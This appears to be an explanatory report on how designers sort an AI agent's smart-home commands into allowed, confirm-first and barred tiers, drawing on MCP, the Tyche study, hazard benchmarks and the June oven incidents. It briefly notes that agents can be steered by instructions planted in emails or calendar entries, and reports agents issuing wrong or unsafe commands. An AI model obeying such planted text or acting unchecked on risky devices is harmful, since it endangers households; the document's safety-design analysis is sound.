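# Risk tiers for connected-device commands that an AI agent may issue unattended

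## AI agents, device commands and the three classes

A connected device is a household appliance, lock, valve or alarm that software can operate over a network. People have long run such devices from phone apps, timers and voice assistants that recognise a limited set of phrases. AI agents can now run them too. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that chooses commands and issues them to devices through software tools. A command is one operation on one device, together with any settings, such as "unlock the front door" or "heat the oven to 200 °C for 30 minutes". In September 2026 Google opened its home platform to outside agents, as Constantin reported in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (2026).

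Whoever builds or configures a system that lets an AI agent control connected devices has to decide which commands the agent may issue on its own. Several schemes sort commands into three classes, or risk tiers: those the agent may issue alone, those that need a person's approval, and those the agent cannot issue at all. The sorting depends mostly on how much physical harm a command can do, how far it can be undone, how it affects the home's security, and whether anyone is there. Designers who share these criteria still put the same command in different classes.

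The examples from here on use one invented household. It has a smart lock on the front door, an oven, a portable electric heater on a smart plug, a motorised main water valve, a burglar alarm and a smoke alarm. A single agent has access to all six. The heater is an ordinary one, so the agent can only switch its power on or off and has no information about what is next to it.

### The path of a command

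Suppose someone in this household says "warm up the study a bit" on a cold evening. Speech recognition turns the words into text, which goes to the language model together with a record of the home's rooms, the devices in them and their current state.

The model can control the plug only through tools, which are functions that another program runs when the model calls them. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). Under MCP, the smart-home platform runs a server. The agent's application requests a list of the server's tools, and each entry gives the tool's name, a description and the settings it takes. The model picks a tool and fills in the settings, the application sends the call, and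 the server runs the tool and returns a result.

An agent can control a device with a short tool call. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for smart-home agents, gives the example of a user who wants a bedroom fan on high. The agent checks the fan's state, switches it on if it is off, and then calls a tool named "control_device" with the fan's identification number, the operation "fan.set_speed_level" and the value "high". A call to turn on the study heater would need only the smart plug's identification number and "turn on".

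A rule can stop the command at five points along this path.

1. Exposure is the platform setting that decides which devices an agent can see and control at all. If the owner leaves the heater's plug out, the model has nothing to select. The open-source platform Home Assistant has such a setting, but also a way around it. According to the platform's documentation, Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, one set of tools reaches only the devices that the owner has exposed, while a second set can perform any action in the home. A new connection offers both sets, and requires an administrator account, until the owner changes the settings.

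2. The model can decline, or ask the user what was meant. With an ordinary language model nothing guarantees that it will. Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026), in *Trail*, made this step firmer. Their system has a model choose a room, then a device, then an operation, and multiplies the three probabilities. A model that gives 0.9 to the study, 0.9 to the heater and 0.8 to "turn on" ends at about 0.65, and the system refuses if that figure lies below a set threshold.

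3. The application that hosts the agent can hold the call until the user approves it. Under the MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a person "should" always be able to deny a call, which is a recommendation and not a requirement. When Claude is connected to Home Assistant it asks permission before using a tool, unless the user has chosen to always allow that tool.

4. The platform can check the call on arrival. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartIntent*, put fixed tests here: whether the output is well formed, whether the device exists and supports the operation, whether the setting is feasible. Zhou (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services*, recommends a policy layer as well, which handles permissions and user confirmation. An MCP server can also answer a call with a request for further input, and that gives the platform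 a place to put a yes-or-no question to a person.

5. The device may have limits of its own. Many portable heaters have a switch that cuts the current when they tip over, and it works regardless of what the agent has sent.

MCP also lets the maker of a tool label it as read-only or destructive, and applications can use the label to decide when to show a confirmation prompt. In a post for Model Context Protocol (2026), the standard's maintainers caution that the labels enforce nothing, since a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete files with it. Each label also covers a whole tool, so if a general tool like the one in *SMH-Bench* can switch a lamp or open a lock, both calls carry the same label. Similarly, a user who tells an application to always allow such a tool, thinking only of the lamp, also allows it to open the lock. To treat the lamp and the lock differently, a rule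 has to check the device and the operation in each call.

### Why an agent raises the question more sharply than a timer

A timer on the same smart plug could switch the heater on at six every morning, and the heater would get just as hot. The difference is who chose the command. With a timer, the owner chose the device, the operation and the hour, can check the rule, and gets the same result every day.

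An agent makes some or all of those choices itself, depending on how the request is worded. *PEC-Home* (2026), a study of how people shorten their requests as they get used to an assistant, gives an example. The user first specifies the bedroom air conditioner, a temperature of 26 degrees and the hour. Later, the user makes the same request by saying "Make it comfortable for tonight", and the agent has to choose both the operation and the settings.

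Those choices can be wrong in ways that the platform's checks will not catch. Masood and colleagues gave seven requests to three language models small enough to run on a computer in the home, using an imagined home with four devices. Some of the errors were invalid commands, such as setting a light to 150% brightness, which a range check stops. Other errors were valid commands. When told "good night, secure the front door", the largest model issued an unlock command and then a lock command. When told "turn off the light" in a home with two lights, all three models switched off the living room light without asking. Even the researchers' own system set the thermostat to 26 °C when told to make a 21 °C room "a bit warmer".

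Seven requests are too few to show how common the problem is, and these were small models; the largest current ones should do better. Still, in a proper stress test that varied the home and its description, Masood and colleagues' system got 85.3% of requests right, compared with 69.8% for a small language model they had trained for the task. Even the better system got about one request in seven wrong, which is a nuisance when the device is a lamp.

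Unlike a timer, an agent may read text other than its owner's requests. Language models follow instructions that they find in text, as the MCP maintainers point out, and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from those that an attacker has planted in an email or a calendar entry.

The difference is one of degree, though. In another *SMH-Bench* example, the user wants the dining-room light on at eight every morning, and the agent writes a timer, which can then run without a model. Designers also don't regard fixed rules as harmless in themselves. Google's *Blocked actions in automations on Android* lists commands that automations built with the company's developer tools may not contain, including switching on a heater.

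### Allowed, confirm-first and barred

The agent may issue an allowed command without asking. Locking the front door at night is a likely candidate. A confirm-first command runs only after a person approves that particular command. A cautious scheme might require this for switching on the oven. The agent cannot issue a barred command even if a person asks it to. If a scheme bars unlocking, the family can still unlock the door with a key or the lock's own app, but not through the agent.

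Confirm-first means that a person approves "that particular command" after the agent has chosen it and before it runs. A request such as "secure the front door" does not count as approval, because it asks for a result and the agent may derive the wrong command from it. If the agent is about to unlock the door, the person must be able to see or hear this and say no. Blanket permission for a tool, given weeks earlier, does not count either, because it turns every command that passes through the tool into an allowed command.

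Other researchers have arrived at similar divisions. *PromptShield Home* (2026) is a small test of whether agents can tell real commands from stray speech and misleading scenes. The correct responses are mostly to execute, to ask the user or to block, though "block" there applies only to the situation being tested and doesn't rule out the command in future. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of language models in heating and ventilation, uses a four-step scale. On the first step, the model advises and a person acts; on the second, the model drafts and a person reviews; on the third, the model acts alone where little is at stake, for instance on comfort temperatures; and on the fourth, it acts alone where safety is at stake, as in an emergency boiler shutdown. The reviewers placed four papers on the third step and none on the fourth, which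 is good evidence of what researchers have been willing to try but not of how often a model on the fourth step would fail.

Any scheme also needs a default rule for commands that nobody has rated, because households keep buying new devices. Under MCP's default rule, an application is supposed to assume that an unlabelled tool changes things and may destroy them. The maintainers add that many servers ship without labels and that applications vary in how strictly they apply this assumption.

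### Two meanings of "unattended"

Here an unattended command is one that the agent issues without a person approving it at that moment, whether or not anyone is at home. "Unattended" can also mean that no one is near the device, as when Masood and colleagues warn of an oven "running unattended". An empty home is one with no occupant present.

A command is unattended if no person approved it, whether or not anyone is home. For example, at six on a winter morning the agent switches on the heater so that the study will be warm by seven. The family is asleep upstairs, but the command is unattended because nobody approved it. At noon the same day, everyone is out, and the agent proposes to warm the study before they return. One of the parents, at the office, gets a message on their phone and taps "approve". This command is not unattended, even though the home is empty.

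These conditions call for different rules. Making the heater confirm-first addresses the unattended command at six, but it helps much less at noon, because the parent at the office cannot see that a coat has slid off the chair onto the heater. A rule that the heater may run only while somebody is home prevents the noon case but still allows the heater to run at six, when the whole family is home but asleep.

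### The four criteria

Physical hazard is the injury or damage a command can cause directly through heat, water, electricity or moving parts. For example, switching on an oven with a plastic tray inside can start a fire.

Reversibility is how fully a later action can restore the earlier state, and how much effort or money that takes. If the agent opens the main water valve while a pipe is broken, closing it again stops the flow but does not dry the floor.

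Security impact is how much a command makes it easier for an outsider to get in or to go unnoticed once inside. Disarming the burglar alarm, for example, hurts nobody by itself, but someone else may then take advantage of it.

The risk of a command depends partly on who is in the home when it runs. If the agent silences the smoke alarm during a fire, people asleep upstairs may die, whereas the same command when no one is home puts only property and pets at risk.

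A designer can rate commands for hazard, reversibility and security impact before an agent issues any of them. Presence changes from hour to hour, so the platform has to check whether anyone is home when a command is issued, using phones, motion sensors or cameras, and it may get this wrong. *PromptShield Home* includes some pairs of test scenes that differ in a single fact, and in one pair that fact is whether the room is empty.

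The same command can get different ratings for hazard, reversibility and security. Unlocking the front door seems mild on hazard and reversibility, because it involves no heat or water and the agent can relock the door within seconds. But it is among the worst commands for security that the household's agent could issue. Locking the same door rates much better on security, which is a reason to rate individual commands rather than whole devices.

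## Rating commands instead of devices: the Tyche study

In 2018, an app that locked front doors at night on Samsung SmartThings, a widely used smart-home platform, could also unlock them, because a single "lock" permission covered locking, unlocking and reading whether the door was locked. *Tyche* (Rahmati, Fernandes and colleagues, 2018) proposed dividing permissions by risk instead of by function. The study concerned apps that a household installs, not AI agents. Dividing permissions this way required a risk rating for each of 146 device operations, and a designer who sorts an agent's commands also needs a risk rating for each one.

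Rahmati and colleagues wanted to limit the damage from malicious or compromised apps. They cite an earlier analysis in which more than 55% of SmartThings apps had more access than they needed. Asking the user about every operation would have solved this, but the researchers expected people to tire of the questions and answer them badly. In an earlier study of Android phones, only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions while installing an app, and only 3% could correctly answer three questions about them.

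As a compromise, Tyche sorts each device's operations into low, medium and high risk. An app requests access to a device at one of these levels, which also includes any lower levels. The night-time locking app requests medium access to the lock, so it can lock the door but not unlock it, because unlocking is high risk.

The researchers could not change SmartThings from outside, so they enforced the levels by rewriting the apps. Their tool adds a check to each app. Before an operation runs, the check looks up its rating in a table and blocks the operation if the rating is above the level the user granted. A platform could check each command from an agent against the same kind of table when it arrives.

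In Tyche, the user grants a risk level once, at installation, and every operation within that level then runs without further confirmation. Even a high-risk permission in the prototype needed only a second confirmation during installation. For an agent, this would amount to blanket permission. Tyche's three levels therefore do not correspond to allowed, confirm-first and barred, and a designer who borrows the ratings still has to decide what each one means for an unattended command.

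### Risk asymmetry and the safe direction

Rahmati and colleagues call it "risk asymmetry" when two opposite operations of one device can do very different amounts of harm. Switching an oven on can start a fire, while switching it off may leave dinner uncooked. Unlocking a door may let in a burglar, while locking it may shut somebody out. The less harmful operation is the safe direction. If a scheme rates the two operations separately, an agent can lock the door at bedtime or turn off a forgotten oven without also having the power to unlock the door or turn the oven on.

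The safe direction varies by device and is not always "off" or "closed". For a smoke alarm it is "on", because a silent alarm can be fatal, while a false one is only a nuisance. Some devices, such as the smart plug discussed later, have no direction that is safe in every home.

Fernandes and Rahmati, who co-wrote the Tyche paper, returned to risk asymmetry as one of the themes of *New Problems and Solutions in IoT Security and Privacy* (2019), a survey of research on connected devices.

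Separate evidence also indicates that the device is too large a unit. In *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, He, Golla and colleagues (2018) asked 425 people whether they would let others, from a spouse to a neighbour, use various smart-home functions. Averaged over these relationships, 32.5% would never let the other person play music through a voice assistant, but 59.7% would never let them order goods through it. With a smart lock, 25.6% would never let others answer the door, and 76.8% would never let them delete the lock's activity log. The questions were about access for people, not software, but the answers differed sharply between functions of the same device. The survey didn't test risk asymmetry, because it treated turning a device on and off as one function for lights, cameras and lawnmowers.

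### From 146 operations to three groups

Three researchers who specialised in connected-device security rated all 146 operations, which covered 61 types of device. Rahmati and colleagues also recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Half of them saw only a short description of each operation, such as "Unlock door lock". The other half also saw an example of misuse, such as an app that unlocks the doors without the owner's knowledge.

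Each crowd worker rated half of the list. The researchers removed people who gave impossible answers about themselves, such as a family size of minus two, and people who seemed to have clicked at random. That left 116 people who had not seen the misuse examples and 94 who had. If the remaining people were split evenly between the two halves of the list, each operation had about 58 ratings without a misuse example and 47 with one.

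The scale had five points: "Not Concerned", "Mildly Concerned", "Concerned", "Very Concerned" and "Would Not Allow". "Very Concerned" was for high-risk actions that are useful when used as intended, and "Would Not Allow" was for high-risk actions "better left disabled". The last point therefore reflects a judgment that the operation should be barred more than it reflects a higher level of risk.

The researchers averaged the scores for each operation and divided the averages into three groups with k-means clustering, which groups numbers so that those in each group lie as close together as possible. The cut-offs fall where there are gaps in the ratings, rather than at a score chosen beforehand, such as 3 or 4 for the start of "high".

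Suppose six commands have average scores of 1.2, 1.4, 2.1, 2.3, 3.4 and 3.8. The tightest three groups are three pairs, and the commands at 3.4 and 3.8 are high-risk. If two riskier commands are added, at 4.8 and 4.9, the tightest grouping puts the new pair in the high group, moves 3.4 and 3.8 down to medium, and merges the other four into low. Four commands have dropped a level although their scores are the same. Clustering can also rate commands too high. In a home with only lamps and a speaker, clustering into three would still produce a "high-risk" group.

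In the actual study, the three sets of raters produced these groups:

| Raters | Number of raters | Low | Medium | High | Average score at which "high" begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security experts | 3 | 62 | 58 | 26 | 2.84 |
| Crowd workers without misuse examples | 116 | 19 | 45 | 82 | 2.43 |
| Crowd workers with misuse examples | 94 | 20 | 57 | 69 | 2.60 |

The crowd workers rated far more operations as high-risk than the experts did. Part of the gap comes from the cut-offs, which differ between sets of raters. An operation with an average of 2.5 is high-risk if the raters are crowd workers without misuse examples, but medium-risk for the other two sets. That average is also only halfway between "Mildly Concerned" and "Concerned", which most people would not call high risk.

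The misuse examples, which included stories about burglars and fires, reduced the high group from 82 operations to 69. For some operations, the example was apparently milder than what people had imagined on their own.

Rahmati and colleagues conclude that users' assessment of risk "closely matches" that of the experts. They base this on the correlation between the two groups' ratings, which was 0.6 without misuse examples and 0.75 with them, where 1 would mean that the ratings rise and fall together perfectly. But a correlation can be high even if one group is more worried than the other, because it shows only whether they put the operations in a similar order. The crowd workers who saw misuse examples placed 69 operations in the high group and the experts placed only 26 there, so the experts left out at least 43 of the crowd workers' 69. The misuse examples also came from the research team,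 so some of the improvement from 0.6 to 0.75 may reflect that the crowd workers had read what security researchers worry about.

This disagreement would be noticeable in an agent's daily use. If the agent had to ask for confirmation before every high-risk operation, it would ask about 18% of the listed operations under the experts' ratings and 56% under the ratings of crowd workers who saw no misuse examples.

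### Lock, alarm and switch

To test the groups, Rahmati and colleagues converted three existing apps.

LockDown locks the doors after a set time of day. Under Tyche, it can no longer unlock them or read the lock's state. Reading the state is in the high group because an app might publish that a door is unlocked. This restriction makes sense for an app that works from a clock, but it would be awkward for an agent. With medium access, the household's agent could send the lock command at bedtime but could not check that the bolt had moved.

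The paper is inconsistent about the risk of locking a door. Its introduction and two of its tables put locking in the medium group, but its description of LockDown says the app asks for "low-risk access". Medium is the better-supported reading. The difference would matter to a designer who lets an agent issue only low-risk commands unattended, because locking the door at night is among the most routine tasks a household would want it to do.

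The SmokeProtector app sounds a siren when a smoke sensor detects smoke. Under the old permissions, an attacker who controlled the app could also turn the siren off. Under Tyche, the app can turn on the siren and the strobe light, which are medium-risk operations, but it cannot turn them off. The paper's table of example ratings leaves out the "off" operation for alarms, but it must be high-risk, since medium-risk access does not include it.

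EnergySaver turns devices off when the home uses too much electricity. It needs only "off", but it keeps access to "on" because both operations are in the high-risk group. An attacker could therefore still use "on" to run a space heater for hours. The researchers explain that users considered "off" high-risk because it can cut the power to a refrigerator or to life-support equipment.

The rating applies to the switch, but the danger depends on what is plugged into it. A person who rates "turn off connected devices" has to consider every appliance the command might affect, and the most dangerous ones weigh heavily in the rating. In the invented household, the plug feeds a heater, so "off" is the safe direction. A platform with this information could let the agent switch the plug off unattended and restrict only "on". But if someone later moved the plug to the freezer, the rule would be wrong,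 and the platform might not detect the change.

Across the three apps, access to high-risk operations fell by 60%. The paper's tables suggest that this figure is based on only five operations: unlocking and reading the lock's state in LockDown, silencing the alarm in SmokeProtector, and "on" and "off" in EnergySaver. After the conversion, only EnergySaver's two remained. This is a good demonstration that the method can work, but not an estimate of how well it would work across hundreds of apps, or for an agent that has to handle requests of every kind.

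### Weaknesses of the ratings

The researchers use the experts' ratings as the "gold standard" against which they compare everyone else's. There were only three experts, so a one-point change in one expert's score can move an operation to another risk group. For example, if the experts gave whole-number scores, an operation scored 2, 3 and 3 would average 2.67 and be medium-risk. If the first expert had given it a 3, it would average 3 and be high-risk.

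The three were also security specialists, which qualifies them to judge what a burglar could do with an unlocked door, but not necessarily how an oven fire starts or what a burst pipe does to a floor. A panel rating an agent's commands would need people who know about fire, water and medical equipment as well.

The crowd workers were all adults, and most were young. Rahmati and colleagues acknowledge that being locked out, an annoyance to most adults, may be a serious problem for an elderly person or a small child. The question also asked only about risk to "you or the people living with you", so a flooded flat downstairs would not have counted.

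Averaging also hides disagreement. If half the raters answer "Not Concerned" and half answer "Would Not Allow", the average is 3, the same as if everyone had answered "Concerned". When raters are split like this, a designer might want to let each household choose. Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, object to uniform rules on similar grounds and train a model to predict which permissions a particular user would grant. Their method could reduce the number of questions people have to answer. But a command that a user would approve can still be unsafe, for example if the agent switches on the oven while there is a plastic tray inside.

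The same objection applies, less strongly, to Tyche. Its ratings measure concern, and nobody compared them with records of fires, floods or burglaries, so the high correlation between experts and users could partly reflect shared mistakes. The ratings are still useful evidence about which commands people would want to approve themselves, and people's concern about unlocking a door probably matches the real danger well.

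Finally, Tyche gives each operation one rating, whatever its settings and whatever is happening in the home. In an example from *SafeAgent* (2025), a project that trains agents on simulated risks, a user wants to heat some eggs, and the agent turns on the microwave without setting a time. *SafeAgent* labels that call as risky and asking the user about the duration first as safe. A rating for an agent's command has to include the settings, because a single rating for "on", as in Tyche, would cover both a microwave set to two minutes and one with no time limit.

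### Later ratings by people and by language models

*Read Between the Lines* (Shezan, Hu and colleagues, 2020) rated voice commands on a much larger scale. The team collected 211,843 commands from the Amazon Alexa and Google Home app stores. Three researchers labelled a sample as sensitive or not, and 404 survey participants judged the keywords the team drew from it. The result was a list of 57 sensitive keywords, and the team's software searched every command for them. On a test set of Alexa commands, the software matched the researchers' labels 95.6% of the time, but it missed about one in eight of the sensitive commands.

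This method covers over a thousand times as many commands as Tyche, but it loses the difference in risk between opposite commands. The software expanded its keyword list with words that people use in similar ways, and opposites fit that description. The team's examples include "arm" and "disarm". Shezan and colleagues list "Lock the door" as a sensitive command, just like unlocking it. If a designer used these labels to decide which commands an agent must ask about, the agent would ask about both.

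Grouping by function also persists in designs for AI agents. In the home-agent proposal described earlier, Zhou ranks actions from ordinary queries to high-risk alerts and asks for stronger authorisation as the risk rises, but puts all "door lock operations" at a single level.

A language model could rate a new device's commands on the day someone installs it. No published study seems to have had a model re-rate Tyche's 146 operations, but several have used models to judge the risk of agents' actions. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) has a model grade an agent's tool calls by how likely a bad outcome is and how severe it would be, which comes closer to measuring harm than Tyche's question about concern. The grades run from 3 for "certain no risk" to 0 for "likely severe risk". Both "likely mild" and "possible severe" score 1, so a command that will probably annoy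 someone gets the same grade as one that might start a house fire.

Models can agree well with people on such scales. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), a safety test for agents in general, an automatic judge came within one point of the human score for tool-call risk in 96.7% of comparisons, though that is a generous standard on a four-point scale. In *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a test of household agents, a model's judgements of whether and how an agent had failed matched the majority of three human annotators almost perfectly. However, the annotators had a written statement of the harm when they sorted the failures by type, and recognising a hazard that has already been described is easier than thinking of it.

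*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five models with human participants on cybersecurity scenarios, and the models systematically gave lower risk ratings. Clustering handles a uniform bias of this kind better than fixed cut-offs do. If a model rated every command exactly one point lower than people do, the cut-offs from clustering would also fall by one point and the groups would stay the same. Under a fixed rule such as "ask the user from 3 upwards", the same shift would unintentionally allow many more commands. But clustering cannot correct a model that underrates only some commands.

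No rater, human or artificial, can make up for information missing from the question. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) show this in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* with fifteen pairs of cases involving industrial machines. The command is the same in both cases of a pair, but the state of the machine differs, so the right answer is "allow" in one and "deny" in the other. For instance, "Switch the heater on" is acceptable when a mixing tank is at 40 °C but not at 92 °C. A rater who sees only the command and answers consistently will give both cases the same answer and get one wrong, which is no worse than the average result of random guessing.

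Taukoor and colleagues tested four fairly small language models. Given the command alone, one model allowed everything and another denied everything, and neither got any pair right. With the safety rules and the state of the machine added, the four models solved 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the fifteen pairs. Larger models would probably use the extra information better, but without it they would still lack facts needed to judge some commands, as would a table like Tyche's. In the invented household, the missing fact may be that there is a coat on the study heater.

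## Physical hazard: ovens and heaters

A designer who rates commands in advance cannot know whether someone has left a coat on a heater, but can estimate what kind of harm a command might do, how severe and how likely that harm is, and how long the device would run before somebody noticed. Ovens and heaters need all four estimates because they are designed to produce heat, and the same "on" command used to cook dinner can start a fire.

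### Kinds of harm and their severity

Researchers who test household robots have drawn up lists of harms that a designer can borrow. *Look Before You Jump In* (November 2026) describes LBJ-Bench, a test that gives models controlling a simulated robot arm 91 dangerous tasks, such as putting a box of tissues on a lit burner. The researchers took hazard types from the UK government's Housing Health and Safety Rating System, which describes 21 hazards in dwellings, and from ISO/IEC Guide 50, an international guide to child safety in product standards. Both documents cover only injuries to people, so the researchers added property damage, using surveys about home insurance and accidents. The final six types are fire, contact with hot things, collisions and falls, electrical hazards, poisoning, and property damage.

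An oven or heater can cause most of these, including poisoning, since a faulty gas heater can give off carbon monoxide. But the researchers left out two hazards in the UK system, "cold" and "heat", because they concern the building rather than a robot arm's actions. An agent that controls a thermostat can make a home dangerously cold or hot, so a designer who borrows the list has to restore both.

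*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) grades the severity of 41 household hazards. Two language models scored each hazard from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores and divided them into four grades: low (below 4), moderate (from 4), high (from 7) and severe (from 8.5). It rates a stove left on as severe, a toaster or microwave left on as high, a running tap as moderate, and an open fridge door as low.

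The two models ranked the hazards in nearly the same order. Three of the researchers' colleagues also compared 30 pairs of hazards from different grades, and a majority of them agreed with the grades on 28 pairs. That supports the order of the grades but not the exact cut-offs. The list doesn't include ovens, so a designer has to place them by analogy. An empty oven probably belongs with the toaster because, unlike a burner, it is enclosed. If the oven has a plastic tray inside, the nearest entry is switching on a stove with plastic on it, which is graded severe.

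### What carries over from robots to device commands

Both tests concern robots that handle objects, whereas the household's agent can only send commands to devices. It therefore cannot cause some kinds of harm, such as dropping a knife, but it also lacks most of the remedies available to a robot. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to toast a sandwich in flammable wrapping. The correct response is to accept the task and remove the wrapping first. The household's agent cannot take anything out of the oven, so it can only withhold the command, choose a milder setting or ask someone to look.

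The robots also had better information. Farag and colleagues gave their models a full written description of every relevant object, and the LBJ-Bench models saw the scene through cameras, yet they still made mistakes. When asked whether an instruction was risky, ten of the twelve LBJ-Bench models recognised more than 87% of the dangerous ones, but when they controlled the robot, only two refused safely in more than 70% of attempts. For ordinary requests such as "turn on the stove", where only the image showed the danger, about half of the attempts ended in harm. The twelve included some of the strongest models available in late 2026, so a model's ability to recognise a danger when asked is a poor reason to let it switch on an oven unchecked.

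Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested in *CAPSafe*, completed 78% of the tasks safely. In 62% of its unsafe runs, the problem was something it left behind at the end, such as an appliance still switched on. Newer models may do better, but a designer can avoid this problem by requiring every heat command to include an end time, so that the oven switches off even if the agent doesn't turn it off.

### Scoring likelihood

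Severity grades leave out how often the harm would occur. A study for METI, Japan's economy ministry, includes this in a formula for appliances that people operate from out of sight. In NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting's *令和5年度産業保安等技術基準策定研究開発等事業* (2024), the formula is:

risk level = (frequency − reduction) × severity

Frequency normally runs from 0 to 10. Severity runs from 1 to 5, where 4 covers a fire or a serious injury and 5 covers a death or damage to the building. The reduction for safeguards is one point for a warning in the manual, two for a feature such as a child lock, and the whole frequency score for a design that removes the danger.

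In one of the consultants' scenarios, somebody hangs laundry above a warm-air heater, goes out, and starts the heater from their phone before coming home. The rising air lifts the laundry, which falls on the heater and catches fire. The consultants score a mistaken command from outside the home at 6 and the presence of flammable things at 2. Because the fire needs both, they multiply 0.6 by 0.2 and then by 10, and round the result, 1.2, to 1. With a severity of 4, the risk level before safeguards is 4. They then reduce it to 0 by assuming the heater blows air no hotter than 80 °C and passes a test in which ten layers of gauze cover its whole surface.

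A designer could use this formula for an agent's commands but would need different numbers. The frequency score of 6 is for a person's slip on a phone and means at most about one case in 100,000. Masood and colleagues' system, described earlier, got about one request in seven wrong. Few of those errors would start a fire, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but 6 is surely too low for an agent. The consultants reserve scores of 15 and above for things that happen more than one time in ten. Using 15 instead of 6 would make the combined frequency 3 and raise the risk level before safeguards from 4 to 12.

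The formula's result indicates priority, not the amount of harm. On the frequency scale, a two-point increase means roughly a tenfold increase in probability, so a 6 is about a hundred times as likely as a 2, not three times. The formula also leaves out how long a device runs before anyone notices, which mattered a great deal for one connected oven.

### The June ovens

In 2019, three owners of the June oven, which people can preheat from an app, reported that theirs had heated up during the night. One had forgotten to take out potatoes roasted at about 5 p.m. According to a Verge article reposted by CodeProject, that oven came on at 1:20 a.m. and baked at 425 °F (about 220 °C) for four hours and 32 minutes. Mic's *Some ovens randomly heated up in the night* describes another that broiled at 400 °F for at least four hours while its owner slept. The third owner woke to a notification that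 the oven had finished preheating.

Engadget's *June promises to fix smart ovens that are preheating accidentally* (2019) reports that June's chief executive, Matt Van Horn, attributed the incidents to user error, such as an accidental tap or an unintended command to Amazon's Alexa voice assistant. If the company's explanation is right, the ovens worked as designed and carried out commands nobody meant to give. An agent that misunderstands a request would have the same effect.

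The Spoon's *June to release software update to prevent accidental oven preheating* describes two changes the company promised. Owners would be able to turn off remote preheating, although it would stay on by default. Later, the oven would use its door sensor and internal camera to cut the heat if it found no food inside. Neither change would reliably have prevented the potato incident, because the owner might not have changed the default and the camera would have detected food. *User Error*, a forum copy of a later article from The Verge, reports that June also changed its app so that a person has to choose a temperature and a cooking mode before preheating. That makes a stray tap less likely to heat the oven, but it does little to stop an agent, which can fill in both settings in a single command.

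A time limit would have helped with all three ovens, whatever the cause. With a one-hour limit, the potatoes would have stopped baking at 2:20 a.m. instead of shortly before six. A confirmation question would also have helped, since a sleeping owner would not have answered it, so the oven would have stayed off.

None of the owners in Digital Trends' *Your smart oven might be more ready for breakfast than you realize* reported a fire. The article also cites a US National Fire Protection Association figure that cooking caused 48% of house fires from 2012 to 2016. That shows why people worry about ovens, but it covers all cooking, including attended pans on a hob, so it cannot be used to estimate the danger of a remote start. Accidents from remote operation seem to be rare. When NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting surveyed 37 Japanese manufacturers, none reported one, although 14% did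 not know. However, the survey found only one connected oven among Japanese makers, so it is weak evidence that starting ovens remotely is safe.

### Off, lower, preheat and cook

Switching an oven off is safe. Lowering the temperature is nearly as safe, but before allowing the command, the platform has to compare the new setting with the current one to check that it is lower. "Set the oven to 150 °C" reduces the heat if the oven is at 200 °C and increases it if the oven is at 100 °C. If the oven is off, the same command may switch it on.

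If nobody comes to the oven, a cooking programme such as "200 °C for 30 minutes" is safer than a preheat command, provided that the right food is in the oven, because the programme ends by itself. A preheat command often has no end time, because somebody is supposed to come and put the food in. The oven is also supposed to be empty during a preheat, but people store trays and pans in ovens.

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) takes a stricter view of both. Its *Guidelines for ensuring safety with the IoT connection* (2021) classify most cooking appliances, along with irons and hair-care appliances, as unsuitable for remote operation because, among other reasons, people can touch their hot surfaces and the risk rises sharply when the operator is elsewhere. "Remote" here means out of sight of the appliance, so starting an oven from upstairs counts. METI also does not accept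 sensors as a substitute for a person who can see the appliance and step in, which would rule out June's camera.

The guidelines advise manufacturers and importers, and they allow for appliances that a maker has redesigned to reduce the risk. They refer to IEC 60335-1, the general international safety standard for household appliances, which has separate requirements for attended and unattended operation. For appliances that accept remote commands, METI recommends a lower maximum temperature than usual and an automatic stop after a set time. It also recommends that fuses and overheating cut-outs work independently of the network connection, so that no command can disable them.

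### Permission at the appliance

A person standing at an oven can check what is inside, but the agent cannot. Some makers make use of this by requiring someone to enable remote commands at the appliance before it will accept them.

NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting describes such a safeguard for washing machines, meant to stop a parent from starting the machine by phone without knowing that a small child has climbed into the drum. In the proposed design, a button on the machine permits phone control, and the door stays locked while the permission lasts. The person pressing the button can look into the drum first, and no child can get in afterwards. Paloma's *スマートスピーカー接続方法*, a guide to connecting the company's water heaters to smart speakers, likewise has the user first use the kitchen control panel to permit operation from outside the home.

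In the invented household, a parent could put a lasagne in the oven at lunchtime, close the door and press the button, and the agent could start the programme at five. The permission should end after one programme, or as soon as somebody opens the door, because after that nobody has checked what is inside. A switch in a settings menu, like June's, gives much less protection because an owner may turn it on once and leave it on for years, effectively giving blanket permission.

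The button makes the command only partly confirm-first, because the parent has checked the oven but has not seen the temperature and duration that the agent will choose. Either the parent has to approve those too, or the oven has to limit them.

### Fixed heating, air conditioners and portable heaters

The risk of a command to "turn on the heating" varies widely by device. Fixed heating, such as thermostat-controlled radiators, stays where it was installed and stops at the chosen temperature. Raising the setting from 19 °C to 21 °C costs some money but is unlikely to hurt anyone.

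An air conditioner has no glowing element in the room either. Its more likely harm is the wrong temperature for someone who cannot correct it, such as a baby or a frail grandparent. NITE's *暑くなったら手遅れです！* (2025), a notice from Japan's product-safety institute, counts 363 air conditioner accidents in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. But many resulted from poor installation or from uses that the instructions forbid, so the figure is a poor measure of the danger of a mistaken command.

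A portable heater is much more dangerous, because people move it around and leave things near it. In the invented household it is also on a smart plug, so "on" means only that the plug supplies power. The heater's own controls determine whether it heats and how strongly. It will run at maximum if someone left the dial there, or stay off if someone switched it off at the dial, in which case the agent may wrongly report that the study is warming up.

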